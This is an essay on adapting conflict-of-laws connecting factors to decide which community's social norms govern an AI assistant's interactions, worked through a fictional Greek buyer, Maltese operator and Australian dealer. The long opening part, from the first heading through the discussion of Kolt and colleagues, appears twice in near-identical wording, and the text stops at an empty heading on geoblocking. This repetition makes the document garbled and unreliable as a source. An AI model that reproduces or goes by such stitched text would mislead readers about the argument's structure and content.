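# Designing connecting factors that decide which community's norms govern an AI interaction

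## What a connecting factor is, and why an AI interaction needs one

Private international law, also known as conflict of laws, is the set of rules courts use when a dispute has links to more than one country. Some of these rules determine which country's law governs the dispute. They rely on connecting factors, which are facts that tie a legal question to one legal system, such as where a person lives or where an accident happened. An AI system that deals with people from many places raises a similar problem, for everyday social norms as well as for law. Someone has to decide in advance which facts about an interaction will count, and in what order.

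Suppose a woman in Greece uses an AI assistant run by a company in Malta. She paid a dealer in Australia for a camera that never arrived, and she asks the assistant to write a warning and post it on a forum for camera buyers. People where she lives expect a cheated buyer to warn others immediately and name the dealer, and they think badly of a buyer who keeps quiet. People around the company expect the buyer to complain privately first. People around the dealer accept public complaints about a business but consider it humiliating to name the owner. These norms are fictional, and the post is lawful in all three countries. Whatever the assistant does, even if it does nothing, it will break a norm that someone involved takes seriously.

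*AI and Private International Law*, by Svantesson, gives the example of a person in Greece who emails someone in Malta about the activities of a person in Australia, so that three countries' laws bear on one message. If the sender instead posts on an American social media site and has friends in 100 countries, the laws of a vast number of countries bear on the post. Respecting everyone's norms is impossible where two norms conflict, as the Greek and Maltese ones do here, and even without a conflict there can be too many norms to manage. Svantesson uses the term "hyper regulation" for a situation in which the applicable rules are too complex for anyone to comply with, yet there is a real risk that some state will enforce some of them.

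### Norms and communities

The definition of a norm has to cover more than law. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) builds one from conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, such as saying "hello" when picking up the phone, where any other word would do as well. A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval. Norms arise when patterns of sanctioning themselves become conventional. Choosing one action over another in a given context is normative when at least one widely shared convention encourages the first or discourages the second. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of a café queue, which no official enforces. Strangers glare at the person who cuts in, or tell them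 off.

On this account, laws are also norms, of the explicit kind that people can state as rules. Other norms are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on who is standing at the wrong distance but can't state the rule.

Leibo and colleagues define a community as a stable group held together by shared ways of resolving and preventing conflict, above all by a shared sense of what is appropriate. A country, a profession or a large internet forum can be a community, and most people belong to several. It seems fair to count the rules of a large camera forum as norms, although Leibo and colleagues reserve that word for sanctioning conventions that extend over much of society. On a strict reading, that would exclude a forum's rules. But they restrict the word to separate norms from the habits of families and friends, who know each other's history, and members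 of a large forum are mostly strangers.

The assistant can't simply work out the right thing to do, partly because there is often no answer that holds everywhere. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) list as a basic regularity of human norms that their content is largely arbitrary, since societies develop different and often opposing standards that function equally well. Not every norm is like this, and a designer can impose a few everywhere as a floor. But the assistant can't determine whether a buyer should complain privately first by reflecting on fairness. It has to know whose norm it is supposed to follow.

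Even a model that could learn any community's norms perfectly would still need a way to tell which community to learn from. *Reading the Room* (2026) observes that norms shift too fast, and vary too much between communities, for a model's training data to keep up. Its remedy takes the community as given and has models infer that community's norms from what they observe there. Even this is hard, because people often sanction by silence or exclusion and don't say which rule someone broke.

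### How courts choose

Courts use connecting factors to decide which law applies to a case. A dead person's domicile can determine which law governs the division of the estate, and the place of a collision can determine which law governs the claim for damages. For AI, a connecting factor is a fact about an interaction, such as where the user lives, that determines which community's norms govern it.

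Company law shows how much the choice of connecting factor matters. Some states apply the law of the place of incorporation, others the law of the place where the company has its actual head office. Michaels's *Globalizing Savigny?* gives the example of Überseering, a company incorporated in the Netherlands that later moved its head office to Germany. German law used the head office as its connecting factor, so Überseering had become a German company that did not comply with German company law and arguably could not even sue in Germany. In 2002 the European Court of Justice held that this result breached the European treaty. Using the place of incorporation also has a weakness, because an interested party can quickly arrange a formal fact like this. Two Danes who wanted to avoid Denmark's high registration costs set up a company called Centros in England, where it never did any business,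 and then applied to register a branch in Copenhagen.

The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny set out the theory behind the method in 1849. As Whytock (2024) describes it in *Politics and private international law*, Savigny sorted each cross-border problem into a category of private law, such as contract or property, and then used connecting factors to find the "seat" of the legal relationship, the one place where it belongs. The method disregards the content of the competing laws and any state's preference about which one applies. If courts in Athens and Sydney both follow it, they should arrive at the same law, and it will not matter where the claimant sues. The legal scholar Symeon Symeonides, whom Whytock quotes, calls this goal "international uniformity of decisions".

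Savigny's system gives uniform results only if courts agree on where the seat is, and they did not agree about companies. Its neutrality is also open to doubt. Patrick Kinsch, another scholar in Whytock's survey, argues that the system reflected the politics of its time, in which the state was supposed to stay out of private life. Whytock himself sees choice of law as answering political science's old question of who governs. Michaels adds that the classical system is built on the state, and doubts that it can hold up as the state's role changes. That doubt is stronger for AI, because an online forum is a community with norms but no territory in which anything could have its seat.

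### The contact points of an AI interaction

The camera case involves three countries but already has more than three links. The table lists the facts a designer could use, including some invented to complete the example.

| Contact point | What it is | In the camera case |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person who gives the instruction | The buyer, in Greece |
| Operator | The business or person that puts the AI system in front of users | The company in Malta |
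| Developer | The company that trained the model | A laboratory in the United States |
| Server | The machines on which the model runs | A data centre in Singapore |
| Venue | The online community or service in which the system speaks or acts | The camera forum |
| Place of effect | Where the consequences are felt | Australia, and anywhere else the dealer loses customers |
| Third parties | People whom the interaction affects but who take no part in it | The dealer, perhaps the dealer's staff |

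A contact point may lie in several places at once, so it becomes a usable connecting factor only when a rule fixes which of those places counts. Svantesson imagines an Italian company that develops an AI tool with its model and data on servers in the United States and Singapore and its staff in India and Nigeria. One could look for the training's centre of gravity or say that it takes place in all of those countries, and Svantesson thinks only a lawyer would expect a single location.

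*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems to follow law and legal methods, gives the fullest statement of the options for AI. The first decision in its table of design decisions is the choice of jurisdiction, to be based on "established principles of conflict of laws". The table lists as candidates the places where the system operates, where its servers are, and where the developer, deployer (roughly, the operator) or user is located. The text adds the location of people whom the system's actions affect or are likely to affect. As evidence, the paper suggests live geolocation data, information about the user or deployer, and contracts that name a jurisdiction. Developers could write the rules for choosing a jurisdiction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's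 first message, and connect the model to regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law.

Kolt and colleagues do not rank the candidate connecting factors. They say only that the nature of the action and where third parties are located complicate the choice. They also leave open who may make that choice: legislators, courts, developers or users. This second gap seems to me more fundamental.

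## What a connecting factor is, and why an AI interaction needs one

Courts use private international law, also known as conflict of laws, when a dispute has links to more than one country. Some of its rules determine which country's law governs the dispute. These rules use connecting factors, which are facts that tie a legal question to one legal system, such as where a person lives or where an accident happened. An AI system that deals with people from many places raises a similar problem, for everyday social norms as well as for law. Someone has to decide in advance which facts about an interaction will count, and in what order.

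A woman in Greece paid a dealer in Australia for a camera that never came. She asks an AI assistant, run by a company in Malta, to write a warning and post it on a forum for camera buyers. The post is lawful in all three countries, but in this example each community has a different, fictional norm about such complaints. People where she lives expect a cheated buyer to warn others at once and by name, and think badly of one who keeps quiet. People around the company in Malta expect a private complaint first. People around the dealer accept public complaints about a business but regard naming its owner as a humiliation. Whatever the assistant does, including nothing, it will break a norm that at least one of these communities takes seriously.

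In Svantesson's *AI and Private International Law*, a person in Greece emails someone in Malta about the activities of a person in Australia, and three countries' laws bear on one message. If the sender instead posts on an American social media site, with friends in 100 countries, the laws of a vast number of countries come into play. Respecting everyone's norms is impossible where two norms conflict, as the Greek and Maltese ones do here, and it becomes unmanageable well before any conflict arises. Svantesson uses the term "hyper regulation" for a situation in which the applicable rules are too complex for anyone to comply with, yet there is a real risk that some state will enforce some of them.

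### Norms and communities

The definition of a norm has to cover more than law. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, like saying "hello" when they pick up the phone, though any other word would do as well. A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval. Norms arise because patterns of sanctioning can themselves be conventional. Choosing one action over another in a given context is normative when at least one widely shared convention encourages the first or discourages the second. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of a café queue, which strangers enforce without an official by glaring at people who cut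 in or telling them off.

On this account, laws are also norms, but explicit ones that people can state as rules. Other norms are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on who has got it wrong even though they can't state the rule.

Leibo and colleagues define a community as a stable group held together by shared ways of resolving and preventing conflict, above all a common sense of what is appropriate. A country can be a community, and so can a profession or a large internet forum, and most people belong to several. Leibo and colleagues reserve the word "norm" for sanctioning conventions that extend over much of society, which on a strict reading would exclude the rules of a camera forum. But they restrict the word to separate norms from the habits of families and friends, who know each other's history. Members of a big forum are mostly strangers, so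 it seems fair to count the forum's rules as norms.

The assistant can't simply work out the right thing to do, partly because there is often no answer that holds everywhere. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a basic regularity of human norms that their content is largely arbitrary, in that societies develop different and often opposing standards that function equally well. Some norms may not be like this, and a designer can impose a few everywhere as a floor. But reflecting on fairness won't tell the assistant whether a buyer should complain privately first, so it has to know whose norm to follow.

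A model that could learn any community's norms perfectly would still need a way to determine which community to learn from. *Reading the Room* (2026) notes that norms change too fast, and vary too much between communities, for a model's training data to keep up. It proposes that models infer norms from what they observe, but it takes the relevant community as given. Even then, inference is hard because people often punish violations with silence or exclusion and don't say which rule someone broke.

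### How courts choose

A connecting factor is a fact that courts use to decide whose law applies to a case. For example, a dead person's domicile can decide whose law divides the estate, and the place of a collision can decide whose law governs the claim for damages. For AI, a connecting factor is a fact about an interaction, such as where the user lives, that is used to decide which community's norms govern it.

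Company law shows why the choice of connecting factor matters. Some states apply the law of the place of incorporation, others the law of the place from which the managers run the company. Michaels, in *Globalizing Savigny?*, gives the example of Überseering, a Dutch company that moved its management to Germany. German law used the seat of management as its connecting factor, so Überseering had become a German company that did not comply with German company law and arguably could not even sue in Germany. In 2002 the European Court of Justice held that this result breached the European treaty. A formal fact such as the place of incorporation has a different weakness, because an interested party can create it with little more than paperwork. Two Danes who wanted to avoid Denmark's high registration costs set up a company called Centros in England, where it never did any business, and then applied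 to register a branch in Copenhagen. The Danish authorities refused, and in 1999 the same court ordered them to register it.

The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny set out the theory behind the method in 1849. According to *Politics and private international law* (Whytock, 2024), he sorted each cross-border problem into a category of private law, such as contract or property, and then used connecting factors to find the "seat" of the legal relationship, the one place where it belongs. Courts using this method ignore the content of the competing laws and the wishes of the states behind them. If a court in Athens and a court in Sydney both look for the seat without considering what their own governments prefer, they should arrive at the same law, wherever the claimant sues. The legal scholar Symeon Symeonides, whom Whytock quotes, calls this goal "international uniformity of decisions".

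The idea has weaknesses that matter when it is applied to AI. Uniformity depends on courts agreeing about where the seat is, and they did not agree about companies. The neutrality is also open to doubt. Patrick Kinsch, another scholar in Whytock's survey, argues that Savigny's system reflected the politics of its time, including a view of society in which the state keeps out of private law. Whytock thinks choice of law answers the old political science question of who governs. Michaels adds that the classical system depends on the state, and doubts that it can keep working as the state's role changes. That doubt is stronger for AI, because a community such as a forum has norms but no territory in which anything could have its seat.

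### The contact points of an AI interaction

The camera case involves three countries but more than three links. The table lists the facts a designer could use, with some details invented to complete the example.

| Contact point | What it is | In the camera case |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person who gives the instruction | The buyer, in Greece |
| Operator | The business or person that puts the AI system in front of users | The company in Malta |
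| Developer | The company that trained the model | A laboratory in the United States |
| Server | The machines on which the model runs | A data centre in Singapore |
| Venue | The online community or service in which the system speaks or acts | The camera forum |
| Place of effect | Where the consequences fall | Australia, and anywhere else the dealer loses customers |
| Third parties | People whom the interaction affects but who take no part in it | The dealer, perhaps the dealer's staff |

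A contact point may lie in several places at once, so it becomes a usable connecting factor only once a rule fixes which place counts. Svantesson imagines an Italian company that develops an AI tool with its model and data on servers in the United States and Singapore and its staff in India and Nigeria. He thinks only a lawyer would expect the training to have a single location. One could look for its centre of gravity, or say that it takes place in all of those countries.

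*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems to follow law and legal methods. Its table of design decisions begins with the choice of jurisdiction, which could be where the system operates or has its servers, or where the developer, deployer (roughly, the operator) or user is located. The text adds the location of people whom the system's actions affect or are likely to affect. As evidence for the choice, the paper suggests live geolocation data, information about the user or deployer, and contracts that name a jurisdiction. Developers could write the rules for choosing into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, and connect the model to regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law.

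Kolt and colleagues do not rank the candidates, but they note that the nature of the action and the location of third parties complicate the choice. They also leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users get to make it. That may be the harder question, because a developer that ranks its own home first gives its own community authority over conversations everywhere, and users who choose for themselves can pick whichever norms let them do as they like to a third party.

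Even if no one chooses a connecting factor, the way a system is trained tends to supply one. Kolt and colleagues say that most alignment techniques train systems either to comply with policies the company has written or to satisfy individual users' preferences. The first kind of training comes close to making the developer the connecting factor, the second comes close to making it the user, and neither takes the dealer in Australia into account.

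### Choosing without a hearing

A court chooses the law after the event. Each party can contest where the other lived or where the loss occurred, and a higher court can correct the result. The assistant has to choose within seconds, before it acts, and the dealer does not know that anyone is choosing. The same rule then applies in millions of other conversations, so a mistake in it can affect many more people than one pair of litigants. Kolt and colleagues observe that lawmakers did not design existing laws for the small decisions of billions of AI agents, and that law is often silent on questions that matter and covers only a small part of what a community values. In the camera case, for example, the post is lawful everywhere, so no court would have reason to choose a law for it, but the assistant still has to choose a norm.

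These conditions favour a hard hierarchy, a fixed order of connecting factors that the system applies without weighing them against each other. The first factor that identifies a community determines whose norms govern the interaction. Suppose the order is the third party's home, then the user's, then the operator's. The norms of the dealer's community in Australia then determine whether the post may name the owner, even if the user, the operator and the server are all linked to other communities. An open-ended test, such as which community has the closest connection to the interaction, would let those other links count together.

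The lack of a hearing is a better reason for a fixed list than speed, since a language model can weigh a dozen considerations in seconds. Nobody is present to object if the model weighs the considerations and decides against the dealer, so the dealer's main protection is a rule that outsiders can read and check beforehand. A shared list would also serve Savigny's aim, because two assistants from different companies would follow the same norms when they receive the same request. The drawback of a fixed order is that, if it is badly chosen, it gives the wrong answer every time the same facts recur.

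### What lawyers have made of the problem

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), the intergovernmental organisation in which states negotiate conventions in the field, is an obvious body to write such a list, but it has not begun. In January 2026 its secretariat reviewed the subject in *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy*. The review notes that automated contracting makes it hard to locate the parties, and hard to identify connecting factors when the contract has no clause choosing a court or a law. On AI, the secretariat promised only to "continue to monitor" developments. It was more specific about decentralised autonomous organisations, which govern themselves across borders through computer code. Candidate factors for these organisations include the location of the core developers, a choice-of-law clause in the code, and the jurisdiction most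 closely connected to the organisation's activities.

The organisation's Council met from 3 to 6 March 2026 and kept to that course. According to HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026), the secretariat is to keep monitoring AI, subject to available resources, and report in 2027. Anything more, including a possible legal framework, needs a separate decision. By contrast, expert groups are already working on central bank digital currencies and digital tokens, one for each subject. As of November 2026, the web page of HCCH's *Council on General Affairs and Policy* listed no papers on the digital economy for the next meeting.

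Private international law aims to be neutral between technologies, and Svantesson thinks lawyers who deal with AI "typically end up with the same search for connecting factors". For instance, a consumer's right to sue at home may depend on whether the seller targeted the consumer's country. If the sale involves AI, that question takes a new form but still has to be answered. Similarly, it is hard to say where AI training takes place, much as it was already hard to say where defamation on the internet takes place. Svantesson does not take this as a reason to wait, since AI regulators can learn from other fields if the problems are old.

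This seems right for lawsuits about AI, and it is a good reason for a designer to start from factors that courts have already tried. But Svantesson is writing about how states regulate AI and how courts handle the disputes. The argument does not apply to an assistant that must itself pick a norm, before acting, on a question that no law covers. Svantesson also says that scholars have made remarkably little progress on which connecting factors justify a claim over online conduct, which limits how much the legal record can help.

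Svantesson has a different hope for AI, first published in 2019, that a system could identify every legal norm bearing on an activity and perhaps reconcile those that conflict. If this also worked for social norms, it would be an alternative to a hierarchy, because nobody would have to choose one community. In the camera case, the assistant might post the warning at once and name the business but not its owner. That could satisfy both the buyer's neighbours and the dealer's. But it would still break the Maltese norm that a private complaint comes first, and the assistant would need a reason to override that norm rather than another.

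## Sorting the questions and setting the tests a factor must pass

Before a court decides which country's law applies, it decides what kind of question the case raises. Lawyers call this step characterisation. Each kind of question has its own connecting factor. In the European Union, if the parties to a sale of goods have not chosen a law, the law of the seller's habitual residence normally governs the contract. When strangers from different countries collide on a road, the law of the place where the damage occurred normally governs the claim. Whether a person is free to marry usually depends on the law of their nationality, domicile or habitual residence.

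These factors suit their questions. A buyer chooses to deal with a seller and can find out where the seller is based. A driver and the pedestrian he hits did not choose each other, and the place of the accident may be the only link that both could have foreseen. Courts tie marital status to a fact that rarely changes, because otherwise a married woman could become single by crossing a border.

Michaels, in *Global Legal Pluralism and Conflict of Laws*, explains that after characterisation the court must localise the connecting factor, which can be hard. If someone posts poison to a victim, the place of the wrong could be where the sender filled the envelope, where the victim swallowed the poison or where it took effect. The court then applies the law of the place it has identified, subject to a few exceptions.

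A single factor for all AI interactions would fail for the same reason that courts need several. If the assistant in the camera case always followed the norms of the user's home, a Greek user who asked how to behave at a funeral in Japan would get Greek manners, and the Australian dealer's reputation would depend on what people consider fair in each customer's home community. The place of effect works better for the dealer but is little help with a diary entry that nobody else will read. The operator's home would always give an answer, but it would apply Maltese norms to everyone.

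### Four types of interaction

A designer can sort AI interactions into four types by who the result affects and whether the assistant acts outside the conversation.

| Type | Example | Who bears the cost of following the wrong norms |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about a place's rules | The buyer asks whether Australians mind when a complaint names a shop's owner | The buyer, and people she deals with on the strength of the advice |
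| Private content | She talks over her anger, or drafts something she will keep to herself | The buyer |
| Content about or sent to others | She has the assistant post the warning | The dealer and the forum's members |
| Actions | She has the assistant ask her bank to reverse the payment | The dealer, the bank and the buyer |

Advice needs its own category because the assistant is describing a norm rather than following one. The correct answer about Australian manners is the same whether the person asking lives in Greece or Peru. There is a stronger case for applying her own community's norms to the assistant's tone towards her.

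Private content differs from content about others because the dealer has no stake in what the buyer says to herself. If the assistant applied his community's norms to her diary, it would restrict her without benefiting anyone. Once the text is on a forum, he can lose customers over it. Actions differ from both because they change someone's money, property, bookings or legal position, often before anyone can object, and a correction may not undo them.

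The boundaries between types need their own rules. A private draft can end up on a forum, so the assistant should classify a text by what it knows when writing it, and treat the text as content about others once the user says she means to send it. Posting is also something an agent does, but it affects people mainly through what the post says, so it seems better to class it as content and keep "actions" for the other things an agent does. In doubtful cases, the assistant should choose the type that takes more account of other people, since they are not there to argue for it.

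The legal categories would be a poor substitute, because most conversations with an assistant involve no contract, injury or marriage. Sorting by subject, such as health, politics or religion, would group together requests that affect different people. For example, a question about contraception and a post revealing that a neighbour uses it share a subject, but they affect different people. More types would also create more boundaries at which the assistant could misclassify a request.

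A more radical alternative is to drop the types and ask which community has most at stake. American scholars developed a version for courts, called interest analysis. As Michaels describes it, a court identifies the legal systems with an interest in the case and often prefers the one that would suffer more if the court did not apply its law. He thinks most choice-of-law methods are right to avoid balancing interests, because balancing belongs inside a single legal system. An assistant using this approach would have to estimate how much Greeks care about prompt warnings and how much Australians care about humiliation. Sorting by type requires less judgement at the time, though the designer still makes political choices when drawing up the types.

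### Splitting one request into issues

Courts can apply different laws to different issues in the same case. Michaels gives the example of a wife who seeks damages from her husband. The court may apply some rules from Italy, where the couple lives, some from France, where the injury happened, and some from Germany, where she sues. Lawyers call this *dépeçage*.

Suppose the buyer asks the assistant, in one request, to post the warning and ask the bank to reverse the payment. The warning is content about someone else, and the reversal is an action. If, for this example, the dealer's home governs content about him and the location of the bank account governs instructions to the bank, the assistant applies the norms of the first place to the warning and those of the second to the reversal.

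1. It separates the two tasks and identifies the disputed point in each. For the post, that is whether to name the owner. For the payment, it is whether to ask the dealer for a refund first.
2. It follows Australian norms on the post, which names the business and leaves out the owner.
3. It follows Greek norms on the payment. If people there expect a cheated buyer to go straight to the bank, it does so.
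4. It checks that the two results can stand together, and tells the buyer what it did and why.

Without splitting, the assistant would have to use one community's norms for both tasks. To protect the dealer from humiliation, it would also have to apply his neighbours' norms to a Greek customer's dealings with her Greek bank.

The check in the last step matters because norms often come in pairs that balance each other. Suppose one community lets a buyer accuse a dealer at once but expects her to correct the post if he pays, while another makes her wait a week but expects no correction. An assistant that took the timing from the first and the rule on corrections from the second would let her accuse the dealer immediately and leave the post uncorrected after he paid, which neither community allows. Any issue that is split off, such as how to complain in public, should therefore be kept whole,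 along with its safeguards.

### Which sets of norms are eligible

A connecting factor can point to a community whose norms exist only as habits, or to several sets of norms at once. The designer therefore has to decide which kinds of norms the assistant may select.

Courts have mostly confined themselves to state law. Michaels treats this as a product of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, since all law was non-state law before the modern state. In his view, a court's own legal system determines whether the court must recognise a set of norms for a particular purpose, and the nature of the norms does not settle the question. A designer can likewise ask whether a forum's rules are fit to govern a post there without first settling whether they count as law.

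Michaels also identifies two practical problems. Non-state law is often less comprehensive than state law, so a rule may direct a court to a community's law on injuries when the community has none. And where a community has no institutions to state its norms, there may be no clear answer until its members have discussed the matter. These problems suggest two conditions for eligibility. The assistant must be able to find out what the norm is, and the norm must cover the question. If either condition fails, the assistant should turn to the next factor on its list rather than invent a custom.

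State law usually meets both conditions when it covers the question at all. Religious law often has texts and recognised interpreters, but schools within a religion may disagree. It can suit a user who asks for it or a dispute between two members, but its claim rests on membership and so is weak for outsiders. Online platforms have written rules and moderators, but their rules also have little claim on people who never joined. Informal custom is the hardest to establish, yet it covers many of the small decisions an assistant makes.

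One could avoid these difficulties by admitting only state law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the best support for that view in *Law-Following AI*. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent is loyal to the person it works for but refuses to break the law for them. They also hold that aligning AI with law is more legitimate than aligning it with values. State law appeals to a designer because a legislature makes it by a known procedure, anyone can look up the text, and courts settle disputes about its meaning. Informal norms, such as the rule against jumping a queue, have no elected lawmakers and no court that can say exactly what they require.

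But the argument from precision is weaker than it looks. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that earlier scholars expected programmers to translate a few legal rules into code, because computers could not interpret open-ended language. Current models can reason about laws as written. A model that can apply a legal standard of reasonable care can probably also apply a forum's rule that members must be civil. The argument from authority is stronger, but it doesn't help with questions the law doesn't address, such as whether the camera post should name the owner. An assistant that followed only the law would settle such questions using habits from its training.

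It therefore makes sense to let state law settle what the assistant must or must not do, and to select social norms for the choices that remain open. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is compatible with this because it concerns legal duties, not manners. It does not help with abusive laws, so a designer needs a minimum standard for those.

### The floor

A floor is a set of norms that applies everywhere, whatever the connecting factor selects. Private international law has two models for this. Under the public-policy exception, a court first finds the applicable foreign law and then refuses to apply a rule whose result would offend the basic principles of its own legal system. A European court might refuse, for instance, to apply an inheritance rule that gives a daughter half a son's share. The second model is overriding mandatory rules, which a state considers so important that they apply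 directly, whichever law governs the rest of the case. For example, a ban on exporting weapons binds the seller even if foreign law governs the contract.

Both models carry over to an assistant. A ban on helping to build biological weapons applies before anyone asks where the user lives. The public-policy exception is more useful for norms that nobody thought to ban in advance. Suppose members of the camera forum customarily publish the home addresses of dishonest dealers, and the designer's list selects the forum's norms. The assistant should refuse to publish the address but still follow the forum's other norms, such as how much proof an accusation needs. If the floor displaced all the forum's norms whenever one was objectionable, it would soon replace the choice between communities.

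OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets minimum standards for adapting its models to different countries. According to the document, a localised system should use local languages, respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values. At the time, OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. In products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, localisation may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires the model to leave something out, each affected response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The model must also identify anything added.

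These limits come from the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules, which are mostly prohibitions, come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. Below them come OpenAI's rules that can vary between products, then developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally "guidelines", which can give way to context alone. Localisation may not override anything above the guideline level "except as it relates to legal compliance". State law, unlike custom, can therefore change what a model tells people about the facts. A government that wants a topic left out has to make a law, and the user should then see that something is missing.

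OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the highest-level commitments, called red-line principles, unchanged. The limit on localisation was among them in 2025, so it appears to have survived. Objectivity also remains a strong default. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from what they seem to want to hear. A user's country alone would therefore not justify slanting an answer.

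The policy does not fully settle which community's norms apply. The 2025 text encourages businesses that build on OpenAI's models to respect the limit on localisation but does not require them to, so an operator like the company in Malta could adapt more than tone. Mowshowitz notes that the new version puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws", but nobody can follow that root rule without first deciding which country's laws apply.

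The same difficulty affects a default that OpenAI added in October on following "relevant social norms", because the Greek, Maltese and Australian norms are all relevant in the camera case. Since it is a default, it may also give third parties little protection. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most of the rules, with firm limits only where people need protection. Unless one of those limits covers the dealer's humiliation, the buyer can probably ask the assistant to ignore his community's norm. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the rulebook.

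### Who wrote the floor?

Whoever writes the floor places one community's norms above everyone else's. OpenAI's root rules, for example, come only from OpenAI. Human rights are a possible alternative, but Michaels argues that nobody can simply presume their priority, even if it is desirable, because serious critiques exist. Appealing to a higher set of norms doesn't settle the dispute, because people can contest that set too.

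His example is the *Kadi* litigation. The United Nations Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of people it associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and gave those people no procedure for challenging their listing. The European Union passed a regulation to carry out the order. A lower European court declined to review the regulation because it regarded international law as superior. The European Court of Justice gave priority to the Union's own law, including its human rights standards, and held that it could annul the regulation. Both courts recognised a highest set of norms but disagreed about which one it was.

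The best reply is to accept that the floor reflects a particular set of values. A court that invokes public policy relies on the principles of its own legal system and need not claim that they are universal. Michaels considers this an advantage of conflict of laws in general, since each system's courts decide from its own perspective without claiming a neutral one. A developer can likewise say openly that it chose the floor by its own principles. Omitting the floor wouldn't make the assistant neutral, because it would then enforce whatever the selected community demanded, including the persecution of that community's own members.

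This reply justifies only a small floor. It excludes the norms that Leibo and colleagues call arbitrary, such as any rule on whether to complain privately first. A ban on publishing a private home address has a stronger case for inclusion, because the danger to the resident does not depend on local manners. Prohibitions are also safer than commands because they leave communities more room, but they still have drawbacks. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict, yet in the camera case inaction would itself break the Greek norm.

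### Six tests for a connecting factor

With the questions sorted and the floor in place, a designer can compare the candidate factors. A good factor should pass six tests.

1. *Determinability.* The assistant can establish the fact before it acts, and a rule picks one place if the fact points to several.
2. *Foreseeability.* The user and the people affected could have worked out beforehand whose norms would apply.
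3. *Resistance to manipulation.* Nobody can cheaply change the fact to get the norms they prefer.
4. *Membership.* The people who must follow the norms belong to the community that made them, or at least chose to deal with it.
5. *Protection.* A third party does not lose the protection of their own community's norms merely because someone else gave the instruction.
6. *Data economy.* The assistant needs little personal data to establish the fact.

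A company's place of incorporation fails the third test, as the Centros case showed. Membership is the hardest test to apply, because people can belong to a community without having a say in its norms, as many minorities do.

New York's courts had to reconcile several of these aims in car accident cases. Some American states had "guest statutes", which limited a passenger's right to sue a driver who gave them a free ride. Under the rules that Michaels quotes from a 1972 decision, if driver and passenger live in the same state and the car is registered there, that state's law decides what care the driver owes. If they live in different states, a driver who acted in his own state and is not liable under its law does not become liable because the passenger's home state is stricter. A passenger injured in her own state normally keeps its protection against a driver from another state. In other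 cases, the law of the place of the accident normally applies. People can rely on their own law at home, and a driver who enters another state accepts some of its norms. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a post can reach every country at once without its author travelling.

The tests will often conflict. The dealer's home does well on protection, but a buyer who knows only an online shop's name may be unable to foresee which country that is. Better evidence of where a user lives makes the factor easier to determine but requires more personal data. Determinability has to come first, because a factor that the assistant cannot establish gives no answer, however fair. The other tests are matters of degree, and their weight depends on the type of interaction. Protection of third parties matters a great deal in content about others but hardly at all in private content. Resistance to manipulation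 matters most where a user could gain at someone else's expense. It would therefore be a mistake to add up a factor's scores on the six tests and pick the highest total.

When a user asks for advice about a place's rules, that place passes every test that matters. She names it herself and expects the answer to concern it, she gains nothing by naming the wrong place, and the assistant needs no data about where she is. If she doesn't name a place and the conversation doesn't make it clear, the assistant can ask.

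## The user's location

The simplest connecting factor is the user's physical location. If the woman with the missing camera opens the assistant in Athens, Greek norms govern the conversation, and if she opens it on holiday in Kyoto a week later, Japanese norms do. Her nationality, her home and the subject of the conversation make no difference.

### The case for local norms

A state makes rules for the people on its territory and has the police and courts to enforce them. *From Conflict of Laws to Global Justice* (Lehmann, 2011) lists three grounds on which states claim that their law applies: the case arises in their territory, it is connected to their nationals, or it touches their interests. Territory suits a designer best because a user is almost always in exactly one country, while she can hold two passports and several states can have an interest in one conversation.

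Social norms follow a similar principle. A visitor to a Japanese home takes off her shoes, even if she doesn't at home, because her hosts have to live with her behaviour and she chose to come. Both reasons apply only if her behaviour affects local people, and a tourist in Kyoto who writes to a camera forum from her hotel room affects nobody there. Being in a place used to mean taking part in its life, but when someone is using an assistant, it often doesn't. Lehmann sees the same difficulty in law, where links to a single state become harder to establish as people's dealings cross borders.

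Using the user's location also fits how states enforce their rules. A regulator can fine a company that has an office or money in the country, but it has much less power over one that has neither. China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026 according to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), cover services for the "public within the territory of the PRC". The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the rules do not mention foreign providers and probably do not apply to offshore companies. An operator that follows the law of the user's location is often obeying the state best able to punish it. This is a good commercial reason to use location to decide which law applies, but not which customs apply, because no regulator enforces customs.

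### How geoblocking works

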